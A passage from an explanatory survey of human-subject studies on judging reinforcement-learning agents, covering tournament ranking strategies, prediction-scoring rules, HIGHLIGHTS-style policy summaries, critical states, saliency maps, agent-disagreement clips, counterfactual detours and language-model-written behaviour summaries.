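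| Find the likely best agent, test it against several others, set it aside and repeat | 6, 0 |
| Draw a record of results and use it to plan further games | 6, 3 |

The person who ran the games side by side switched between agents 357 times, over 20 times as often as anyone else. Comparing all the agents at the same stage of play helped this participant discard the false idea that a steep slope in one of the charts indicated a good player, but it didn't lead to a good ranking. Starting with a search for the best agent led to both a perfect ranking and the worst one in the study, so the approach alone can't explain the results.

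Participants' notes show how much people can forget of the little they watch. One participant with a perfect ranking drew a small diagram for each of the six agents, listing its opponents and results, which made it easy to see which pairs they hadn't watched yet. Another wrote down only the winners and later concluded that they hadn't watched the weakest agent, because it had no wins on the list. That agent had played in three of the seven games they had seen so far.

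### Many games or close watching

Participants also had to decide how long to spend on each game. Four watched many games quickly, with a median of 13 games at about three minutes each, and placed 4.25 agents correctly on average. Five watched fewer games, studied each one for longer, and averaged 2 correct placements. The tenth person watched few games and didn't spend long on them.

One of the close watchers saw the best agent play only once, when it lost to the third-ranked agent. This participant ranked the best agent third and got every other position wrong too. Afterwards, they said that the agent "might have been smarter" and that they would have liked to see it once more.

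At the other extreme, one participant watched 34 games. About a quarter were upsets, more than the tournament average. In one of them the worst agent beat the best, which happens in only 2.5% of games between the two. The participant also saw the best agent win the other four games between them, and ranked all six agents correctly.

The arithmetic of upsets suggests that assessors should watch more games and study each one less, but the study is much weaker evidence for this. The ten participants chose their own strategies, and those who watched many games may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they read a board or how carefully they tracked results. Their average of 4.25 correctly placed agents also depends on two perfect rankings. The other two people in that group placed 2 and 3 agents correctly, about the same as the close watchers. To show that watching more games causes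 better rankings, researchers would have to assign people to strategies at random.

Ranking also favours people who watch many games, because the true order is based on the number of wins. People who watched closely learned things that a count of wins leaves out. One noticed that an agent gave very low scores to obvious defensive moves, and another found the exact move at which an agent passed up a win. An auditor needs to know about such faults to predict when the agent will fail. The people who watched many games often wrote "Nothing" when asked what in the charts had helped them. A computer can count wins without anyone watching, as the tournament shows, so an assessor's time may be better used on close study, even though it produced worse rankings.

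Participants' ratings might be an easy way to supplement a final verdict. After each game, participants rated both players from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). Averaged over all ten participants, these ratings followed the true order more closely than the final rankings did. This is a reason to record judgements during the session, but it doesn't prove that one assessor's ratings would be more accurate than the same assessor's final ranking, because averaging cancels out individual errors.

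### Better ways to score a prediction

Researchers often ask people to predict an agent's next action because the answer is easy to check. The measure gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people watch an agent play the same noughts-and-crosses game three times and then predict four of its moves in another game. The right square was chosen by 10 people for the first prediction, 3 for the second, 3 for the third and 80 for the fourth.

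The fourth move was easy to predict because it won the game. On the second move, 3 of 86 answers were correct, which is about what random guessing would produce, but the participants weren't guessing at random. About 62% of them chose the same square, which the agent had ranked among its four best. Scoring answers as right or wrong treats those participants the same as someone who chose the worst square on the board.

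The remedy that Koujalgi and colleagues propose is to use the agent's own estimates to measure how wrong a prediction is. If the agent takes action â and a participant predicts action a, then

loss in value = V(â) − V(a),

where V is the agent's estimate of how good an action is. *Loss in rank* is the number of places between the two actions when the agent's options are listed from best to worst. At the first decision in the four-quadrant game, for example, the agent's estimates for the four attacks were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second-best attack has a loss in value of 59, and someone who predicted the third-best has a loss of 315. Their losses in rank are 1 and 2, which hides how much worse the second mistake is. Ranks are useful when an agent's estimates have no natural unit.

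Partial credit made little difference to the findings. Right-or-wrong scoring of the noughts-and-crosses predictions showed no significant differences between groups with different charts. Scoring by loss in rank, which gives partial credit, showed one significant difference, on the first move, where people who saw one particular pair of charts did worse than the rest (p = 0.042). With four moves and more than one scoring method, a single result so close to the threshold could easily be chance.

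Some of the noise comes from the agent, and no scoring rule will remove it. The agents in the ranking study picked at random among moves they scored almost equally, so that games could vary. Koujalgi and colleagues adapted their agent from that study. On the first move, their agent scored its best square at 0.212 and the next best at 0.201. If it kept the ranking study's randomness setting, it was only about 12% more likely to choose the best square than the second best, so even someone who understood the agent perfectly would often have predicted the wrong square.

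Asking about something larger than a single move avoids part of this problem. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend judging explanations by what people can do with them and suggest several tasks. In goal prediction, researchers train several agents with different rewards, and participants choose from a list the goal they think a given agent is pursuing. This would reveal when an observer wrongly thinks an agent is concerned with safety, but it requires training an agent for every goal on the list. Participants could instead predict the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, although researchers have no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goals are.

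Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people what change in the situation would make the agent act differently. This may be their most useful task for an audit. Someone who understood the four-quadrant agent would know that it attacks the tank when all the other enemies are removed, and could predict its behaviour on many unfamiliar maps. Researchers can easily check the answers by running the agent on the altered map, though finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computing. As with the other tasks, the results depend on which situations the researchers choose to ask about.

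*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analyses 607 papers that include user studies. Most of the studies are hard to reproduce, fail to discuss their limitations, or lack a baseline or placebo explanations for comparison, and few resemble real use by the people an explanation is meant for. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow noted a problem with measures that involve no users in a talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus*. Researchers define and measure qualities such as complexity and fidelity in different ways, which makes results hard to compare.

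By these standards the 14-decision study is better than most. It had a control group, its materials are public, and its authors listed its weaknesses. But it had no placebo group, so some of the benefit of seeing both kinds of explanation could have come from spending longer on each decision. Its participants were also mostly students, and they received $20 however well they predicted. A professional auditor would have more reason to concentrate and would probably know more about the task, but neither experiment shows how much difference that would make.

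## Showing the decisions that matter most to the agent

Anderson and colleagues picked their 14 decisions by hand. An assessor with thousands of recorded games needs software to do this, with a rule for telling important decisions from trivial ones. One family of rules uses the agent's Q-values. When the Q-values of all the available actions are nearly equal, the predicted reward is about the same whichever action the agent takes. When they are far apart, a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward, so the decision probably deserves one of the few places in a summary.

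### Three ways to score a state

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it makes little difference whether the car speeds up or slows down slightly. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. They call the second situation a *critical state*. To find such states, they subtract the average Q-value from the highest and check whether the result exceeds a threshold t:

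max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

Subtracting the average Q-value in a state from the highest gives what the agent would expect to lose by picking an action at random. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) subtracts the lowest Q-value instead, which gives the expected loss from taking the worst action. This score comes from research on agents that teach other agents and must decide when advice is worth giving. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the second-highest Q-value, which gives the expected loss from taking the second-best action.

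The rules can disagree about which of two states matters more:

| Q-values of the four actions | Highest minus average | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

In the first state, three actions are fine and one is disastrous. In the second, only one action is good. If a summary had room for only one state, Amir and Amir's rule would pick the first, and the other two rules would pick the second.

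An auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer Amir and Amir's rule, because one terrible action is enough to give a state a high score. Amir and Amir acknowledge, though, that the rule may not make sense when there are many actions. Some action is then nearly always terrible, and no reasonable agent would consider it. Using the average can instead give a low score to a state where one action is disastrous. If one of ten actions is worth 10, one is worth 0 and the other eight are worth 9, the highest value minus the average is only 1.8.

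Huber and colleagues switched to the second-highest value because two of their three agents clearly avoided some of the nine joystick actions. Training had therefore provided little evidence about those actions, and their Q-values could be arbitrarily low. But the new rule also misses important decisions when two actions are equally good and the rest are disastrous. Q-values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, for example, give a score of zero. This could easily happen in their game, where "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect.

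Some agents have no Q-values. Their policy gives each action a probability, and they pick actions at random using those probabilities. For these agents, Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, is below a threshold. With four actions, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.39.

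Using low entropy to identify critical states doesn't work for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because its entropy is zero everywhere and every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that gives the agent extra reward for acting randomly, so it learns to be decisive only where the choice affects the outcome. Even then, they found using Q-values more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of the simulator to raise its entropy.

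### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm turns these scores into a short video. It runs the agent in simulation and scores the state at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in their experiments. Until it has that many, it accepts a clip of any state. After that, a new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one only if its state scores higher. The clips that remain after 50 games are the summary.

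A single frame rarely shows what the agent was doing, so each clip covers 40 steps: the important state, the 29 steps before it and the 10 after it. To keep clips from overlapping, the program skips about 50 steps after accepting a state. As a result, if it accepts a minor crisis and a major one follows 20 steps later, it never considers the major one.

The five highest-scoring states may also be nearly identical. For example, a summary of a Pac-Man agent might hold four clips of Pac-Man cornered by ghosts, with scores of 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one of him reaching a power pellet, with a score of 30. If another clip of him cornered then scored 82, HIGHLIGHTS would drop the power pellet clip, and all five clips would show him cornered.

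A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first finds the clip most similar to the new state and compares scores only with that one. If the closest match is the cornering with a score of 80, the new clip replaces it and the power pellet stays. Measuring similarity requires a numerical distance between states, and a poor choice of distance can make different situations look alike. The variant can also exclude a kind of situation missing from the summary, because the new state still has a nearest neighbour among the clips and is added only if it scores higher than that neighbour.

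Huber and colleagues avoid this in their version. They record the agent's play first, sort all the states by score, and add them from the top down, skipping any too similar to a clip already chosen. To deal with duplicates, Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 10% of 10,000 recorded steps of a driving agent, grouped them into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state from each.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

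Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries help people choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play for them. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

The researchers compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing five clips. One used the first clips from the agent's play, as if an assessor had watched until time ran out. The other chose clips at random. With HIGHLIGHTS, people's odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the best one.

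The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the best, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir think this happened because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which looked reckless to viewers.

In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV both beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the 200-episode and 400-episode agents, making the odds of a correct choice about four times as high. People often explained their choice by mentioning a clip in which the weaker agent got eaten. That is a sensible reason, but with only five clips, one event can decide which agent someone chooses, and another 50 simulated games might have produced a summary without it.

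The right answer in these experiments was the agent with the higher average score. So the results are good evidence that the summaries convey how well an agent plays, but weaker evidence that they would help an assessor find a particular fault.

In the second experiment, participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary leaves out and may assume they have seen enough.

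### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues studied when a person should take over from the agent, which is closer to an auditor's question. They trained two driving policies, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle. Sixty people each saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states per policy, one minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of them critical.

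People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. This is the best result for critical states, because people could hardly have told the two policies apart by crash rates alone. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not statistically significantly.

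In the same experiment, however, people who had seen critical states were less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy in the seven critical situations. They were better at telling the policies apart, but they also trusted the worse one more than the other groups did, and it couldn't handle two of the seven situations.

The weaker policy's critical states may have made it look better than it was. Huang and colleagues noticed that these states showed simpler traffic, on average, than the better policy's. If an agent's Q-values differ sharply only in easy situations, its summary will consist of easy situations, and it may handle most of those well. An expert could take the simplicity as a warning, as Huang and colleagues did, but someone who doesn't know what a harder summary would look like may just see competent driving.

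### Adding saliency maps and reward bars

A clip shows what the agent did but not why, so Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. They computed the maps by working backwards through the neural network from the Q-value of the chosen action, scoring each pixel by how much it contributed to that value.

They trained three agents on the Atari version of Pac-Man. One pursued points in the usual way, one received reward only for power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost ate it. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries or random clips of ordinary play, with or without maps. They chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones.

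| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct choices between agents | Mean score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.7 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.6 |

People who saw random clips without maps did barely better than guessing when choosing between agents. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made people significantly better at both choosing between agents and naming objects. With maps, the clips made them significantly better only at naming objects. The maps had no statistically significant effect on either task. Their effect came closest to significance with random clips, where they raised correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps also described the agents' strategies somewhat better than people who saw the clips alone (p = 0.088).

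Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought that highlighting spread across the maze meant a good agent was taking everything into account, when the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues also found that the maps depended too little on which action the agent was choosing, so a map might not show why the agent went left instead of right. All these findings come from one Atari game, and Saulières found that most experiments with saliency maps for agents also used Atari games.

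In this study, the choice of states made more difference than the explanation added to them. Huber and colleagues point out that every study of explanations involves such a choice, even if the researchers don't treat it as part of the experiment. For example, Anderson and colleagues' saliency maps might have looked more or less useful with a different set of 14 decisions.

Reward bars combine better with these summaries. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out the priorities of agents in a driving game and in Pac-Man. The bars helped more than the HIGHLIGHTS selection, and using both helped further when the agents' priorities were nearly the same. The task favoured the bars because they display an agent's priorities directly.

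### Dangers missing from the agent's estimates

Importance scores are calculated from the agent's Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose that three actions in some state are safe and the fourth is disastrous, but the agent's Q-values are 9 for each safe action and 10 for the disastrous one. The agent will take the disastrous action. The state scores only 1 by Amir and Amir's rule and 0.75 by Huang and colleagues', so it will almost certainly not appear in the summary. If the Q-values had been 0, 0, 0 and 10, the agent would have made the same mistake, but the state would have scored much higher and an assessor might have seen it. These summaries can therefore reveal mistakes only in states where the agent's Q-values are far apart.

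The same asymmetry applies when an agent misjudges the stakes. If it exaggerates a danger, the assessor has a chance to notice. In the four-quadrant war game, the states where the agent's "paranoia" about allies was worst would tend to come first in a summary. But no reward category covered tanks, so a dangerous tank would probably add little to a state's score, and a fault confined to states with such tanks would probably stay hidden.

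Amir and Amir recognised that weak agents might fail to pick out the states that people consider important. Their results provide some weak evidence of this. Participants preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the simpler summaries for all three agents, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. The weaker agents may have had fewer skills to display, or their Q-values may have been too inaccurate for selecting good clips. If inaccurate Q-values were the cause, HIGHLIGHTS works worst on weak agents, even though they most need an audit.

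As a remedy, they suggested combining the importance scores of several agents. This would help if the agents had different blind spots, but agents trained with the same reward in the same simulator may well share them. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes a way to evaluate summaries without access to the agent's Q-values, by training a group of models to approximate those values. This could help an outside auditor when a company won't give access to its system. But the scores still depend on the agent, because an accurate approximation also reproduces the agent's errors.

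Huang and colleagues instead treat a missing critical state as a warning. If none of a car's critical states involves a red light, a passenger can conclude that the car hasn't learned to treat red lights as important, and can refuse to ride or be ready to take over at the next red light.

They tested this reasoning with 72 people and the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They made up the sets of critical states themselves so that each contained at most one error. One group saw a correct set with two states. Another saw the same set without the state in which the paddle has to move up at once to reach the ball. A third saw the paddle move the wrong way in one state. Other groups saw states that weren't critical, or just read that the policy won 95% of its games.

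People who saw the wrong move trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set of critical states, but people whose set was missing a state trusted it about as much as those who saw the correct set. There was weak evidence (p = 0.11) that people whose set lacked a critical state or included an unnecessary one took control somewhat more often. With only about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, Pong should have been an easy test, because viewers had only two or three states to think about.

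With a real agent, an absence is harder to interpret. Ten clips can't cover every danger on the road, so red lights may be missing only because other states scored higher. Huang and colleagues consider the burden on the viewer the main drawback of their approach. An assessor could make absences easier to notice by listing dangerous situations before watching the summary, and could then test the agent directly in any that don't appear.

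### A sample of extremes

The clips also give a poor idea of what the agent usually does. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, five clips of 21 states each came from a recording of 10,000 steps, so participants saw about 1% of the agent's play, and the clips were selected for being unusual. A summary of a driving agent could be full of near-collisions even if the agent cruises safely nearly all the time.

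Importance sampling can't correct this, because a rule that always takes the highest scores gives most states no chance of being selected. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give a single event too much or too little weight. A note beside each clip showing how often similar states came up in the recording would be easy to add, but it wouldn't show how well the agent handled those other states.

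Researchers now often use HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a baseline for newer methods. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summaries were better for understanding the agent's behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. Ofra Amir, one of the two inventors of HIGHLIGHTS, co-authored this study and those by Huber and Septon, so much of the evidence about the method comes from her and her co-authors.

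The videos looked weaker in a fault-finding task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students tried to work out why a simulated car sometimes lost control. The researchers had combined two policies, one that drove normally and one that tried to hit other cars. The second policy took over whenever the car was in the second lane and just above another car on the screen. Five students had 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips sorted by importance, while the other eight could search for clips of situations they specified.

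The five complained that many clips showed the moments around a crash but not what had triggered it. The Q-values may be part of the reason. The normal policy had learned to drive without any such trigger, so its Q-values would give no special importance to the situation that set off the crash.

Four of the five students who couldn't search had included the correct trigger among their first guesses, after seeing two example videos. Three of those four later gave it up for a vaguer answer, and only one of the five finished with the exact trigger, compared with four of the eight who could search. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, and the final question was stricter because it allowed only one answer. But the five students' difficulty is understandable, because to test a guess about the second lane they needed to see the car there with and without another car below it, and they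 couldn't request those clips. One of them viewed clips 108 times and still gave only a partly correct answer.

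## Showing varied, contrasting and unfamiliar situations

Importance scores can miss situations where the agent's Q-values are close, even if one action would be disastrous. Other selection rules use different information, such as how unusual a situation is, how consistently the agent acts in it, or whether another agent would act differently.

### Cases that are doubtful or unlike the training data

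Some of these ideas come from research on programs simpler than agents. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied classifiers, programs that learn from examples to label inputs, for instance by sorting emails into folders. Often only the inbox's owner can tell whether a label is right, and few owners will check more than a handful. Margaret Burnett, who later co-wrote the peephole paper, was a co-author.

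Three rules have been proposed for choosing which messages to check. The confidence rule picks the messages whose labels the classifier rates least likely to be right. The distance rule picks those worded least like the training examples. The missing-words rule picks those with the fewest of the 20 words that best distinguish the categories.

In automated trials on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails, all three rules found significantly more failures than random choice. One news classifier mislabelled only 3.5% of all stories, but 63% of those chosen by the confidence rule. Checking a typical example of each category, as a user might do without guidance, was usually no better than random choice, because even poor classifiers tend to get typical cases right.

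But the confidence rule almost never finds what Groce and colleagues call *surprise failures*, wrong labels to which the classifier gives high confidence. The distance rule doesn't use the classifier's confidence. In three of the six combinations of data and algorithm, it found surprise failures significantly more often than random choice did, at every confidence threshold the researchers used to define a surprise.

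Forty-eight people without a computer science background then tested a classifier that sorted messages into four topics. They had ten minutes for each batch of 200 messages, in which the classifier had made 30 mistakes. The more a message deserved checking, the darker the green square beside it was. On average, people found 12.2 mistakes with the confidence rule, 10.3 with the distance rule, 10.0 with the missing-words rule, and 6.5 without guidance.

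One of the hardest mistakes to find was a short question about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, which the classifier had, with high confidence, put under computers instead of religion. Only 9 of 24 people found it with the confidence rule, which gave it low priority, compared with 19 of 23 with the missing-words rule, which gave it top priority.

The software also copied each verdict to similar messages with the same label, so about 55 judgements covered 117 messages. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, only a modest improvement on the 85% of labels that were correct to begin with. With some 55 copied approvals per session, the software marked four or five of the 30 mistakes as correct. The version without guidance had neither priorities nor copied verdicts, so the study can't show how much each helped.

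All of this is harder for agents because their decisions come in sequences. A user can see at a glance that an email is in the wrong folder, but whether a move in a game was wrong may depend on what happens twenty moves later. An agent's choices also help determine which states it reaches, whereas the emails are already in the inbox. Distance from the training data is a weaker guide to where the agent will make mistakes, because it may have visited a state thousands of times without learning the right action there. Copying a verdict from one state to a similar one is risky when a small difference, such as a car one square closer, can make a safe step fatal.

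### Common, rare, uncertain and difficult moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a set of selection rules for agents. Their software counts how often an agent visits each state, which actions it takes there and which states follow. The counts directly identify frequent and infrequent situations. To find certain and uncertain decisions, the software measures how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the N available actions:

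evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the share of visits to the state on which the agent took action a. The result is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took all of them equally often.

The software also uses the value of a state, which is its highest Q-value. A *minimum* is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state seen to follow it, so by the agent's estimates its situation can't get worse at the next step. A *maximum* is a state whose value is no lower than that of any state seen to follow it. The software can also trace a likely route from a minimum to a maximum, to show how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

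Sequeira and Gervasio tested these rules on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and jumps across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. One of their three agents played well. Another could detect cars from much further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third had lost 10,000 points for each death in the river during training, instead of the usual 200, and never reached a lilypad.

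The analysis covered 77 people, each of whom saw six of eleven kinds of summary. Most summaries showed the three agents side by side, with four five-second clips of each. People rated how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed. The table compares the pattern of their ratings across the three agents with the agents' real results. A score of 0 means the two patterns match, and 1 is the worst possible score.

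| Clips shown | Error in judging progress | Error in judging need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two frequent, two infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain decisions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip for each of six rules | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should balance good and bad moments. Summaries that combined frequent and infrequent situations did well, which supports this, but summaries that showed only decisions the agent was certain about did about as well, and so did a single sequence. Adding variety can also make a summary less useful, as people who saw one clip for each of the six rules were poor at judging the agents and were the least confident.

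The best rule also depends on the agent. Minima were a poor basis for comparing the three agents, but they gave people the most accurate idea of how far the overcautious agent could get. An assessor won't usually know in advance which kind of agent they have.

No summary gave people an accurate idea of the agent with the river penalty. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was that it wouldn't jump onto the logs. The study measured where an agent needed practice by counting its deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. It usually died when a car hit it as it left the grass next to the river. Anyone who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would therefore have made the summary look less accurate.

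Counting visits works in this version of Frogger because each agent registers only one of six things in each of four directions, which allows at most 6⁴ = 1,296 states. If an agent saw the whole screen, it might encounter almost every state only once, so nearly all states would count as rare. The counts also combined 2,000 training games with 2,000 later ones, so some decisions may have looked uncertain only because the agent was still exploring.

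### Examples that people can generalise from

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* describes a way to choose the states from which an assessor can best guess what the agent does elsewhere, using a computer model as a stand-in for the viewer. For a summary of k states, the software looks for the set T that maximises

agreement between π̂(T, M) and π*,

where π* is the agent's policy and π̂(T, M) is the policy that the model M reconstructs from T.

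The researchers tried two models. One uses *imitation learning*, which predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. To build a summary for this model, the software repeatedly adds the state that most reduces wrong predictions about the other states. The other model uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards behind the agent's behaviour and works out the best actions for those rewards. For this model, the software selects stretches of play that narrow down what the rewards could be.

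A summary designed for one model can be nearly useless to another. On nine questions about an agent that moved over a grid of coloured tiles, two models each got at least 78% right with the summary designed for it and at most 22% with the one designed for the other model.

The researchers then gave the summaries to 147 people. In a simulated HIV treatment task, 78% said they had predicted the agent's actions by looking for similar cases. People given the imitation summary were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing. In the coloured grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference, and people were right 38% and 37% of the time. People who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, while those who described matching examples got 27%. Only 31 people described either approach clearly, and they had chosen it themselves, so this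 is weak evidence that looking for a goal works better.

Some people also relied on features the agent didn't use. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had said that it navigated only by tile colour. A summary designed around a model of the viewer can't allow for every such theory.

A more serious drawback for audits is that this approach aims for accuracy across all states. If an agent acts sensibly in 99% of states and absurdly in the other 1%, a summary that leaves out the absurd behaviour can still lead to predictions that are 99% accurate. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent's actions are the best for some set of rewards, which an auditor can't take for granted.

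### Where two agents disagree

Separate summaries may not help an assessor choose between two competent agents, because both may handle the most important moments the same way. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) instead show moments when the agents would act differently. Their software lets one agent play and checks at every state what the other would do. When the actions differ, it lets the second agent continue from that state for a few steps, records the result, and then returns to the first agent's game. It then swaps the roles, because the agent that is playing influences which states come up.

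Many disagreements make little difference. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by comparing the states in which the agents end up. They put each agent's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate

importance = |V(first agent's end state) − V(second agent's end state)|,

where V is the sum of both agents' values for that state. If both agents value the first end state at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, the importance is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The assessor sees clips of five highly ranked disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once.

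In an experiment with 74 people and three reasonably good Frogger agents, people who saw the agents' disagreements were significantly better at choosing the stronger agent in all three pairings than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. But the HIGHLIGHTS group watched the two agents in separate videos, so the other group's advantage may have come partly from seeing them together.

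The results were less clear when 45 people compared the priorities of simulated drivers, such as speed or keeping their distance from other cars. Disagreement clips were significantly better in one comparison, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did somewhat worse on another question, though not significantly.

The ranking formula may be partly responsible. Suppose each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. The two agents' values for each state then sum to 1.1, so the disagreement gets an importance of zero. The formula ranks a disagreement higher when, by both agents' estimates, one agent ended up worse off. It can discard real conflicts between priorities, even though Amitai and Amir give the choice between safer and faster cars as a reason for comparing agents.

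A disagreement summary also can't reveal a mistake that both agents make in the same states. An auditor with only one agent could compare it with an earlier version or a retrained copy, but there is little research to draw on. Saulières counted 29 works on policy summaries, and only two compared policies.

### Steering the agent off its usual path

If an agent always starts in the same room and has learned one route to its goal, recordings of its normal behaviour won't show what it would do in the room next door. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) use a second policy to take the agent there. They pause the agent at a random moment, let the second policy choose the actions for a fixed number of steps, and then return control to the agent. The assessor watches what the agent does next.

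Frost and colleagues tested how well people could predict an agent that usually reached its goal from a familiar room of a simple four-room grid and usually failed from an unfamiliar one. People watched ten clips of the agent in the familiar room, then picked which of three videos showed what it would do in the unfamiliar room. Those who had seen randomly chosen ordinary clips were right only 4% of the time, and those who had seen the agent's most decisive states were right 15% of the time. Both groups did worse than guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time. Some people seem to have assumed that the agent would do well everywhere, having seen it only in the room where it usually succeeded.

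People who had seen the agent after a detour were right 36% of the time. This was significantly better than the other groups but hardly better than guessing, and each group had only ten people. In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from different rooms. The detour group was right 69% of the time, not significantly more than the other groups' 63% and 64%.

The detours lead to states that are possible under the simulator's rules, but not necessarily likely. This is still better than placing the agent in an arbitrary state or generating one with a neural network, which can produce situations that could never occur. Without better information, Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states evenly. Real use is unlikely to be so even, so an assessor could spend most of the session on situations that rarely arise. If the assessor knows roughly what will change,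 the second policy can steer towards the relevant states instead, for example by staying close to familiar ones.

The method should also help if the environment's rules change in only a few places, since the agent may then end up somewhere unfamiliar but otherwise behave as before. It is unlikely to help if the rules change everywhere, as they might for a robot on ice, or if the agent starts somewhere it could never have reached in the training simulator. The experiment tested only a new starting room and used a hand-written exploratory policy, which would be hard to write for a complicated task.

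Even an unlikely state can expose a fault. If an agent gets lost one room away from its usual start, it has probably memorised a route without learning how to find the goal. An auditor would want to know this even if nobody planned to start the agent there. As with other selected cases, though, the failure rate in unlikely states doesn't show how often the agent will fail in use.

### Written summaries of many episodes

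All these methods leave the assessor to interpret a few clips. In their 2025 study, Admoni and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, describe an agent's behaviour over 50 episodes. Software first put every observation and action into words, such as the position of a key or a left turn. The language model then wrote ten summaries of the whole record. Admoni and colleagues scored how close each summary's meaning was to the average of the ten and kept the fifth closest, as a compromise between general statements and specific details.

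Most participants preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, though they were no better at recognising agents from the texts. When asked about an agent that could see only nearby squares, readers were also significantly more confident than people who had watched clips.

Some readers may have trusted the text too much. One said it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", including a rule to turn right at walls. The language model had inferred this rule from descriptions of the agent's behaviour, without access to its neural network.

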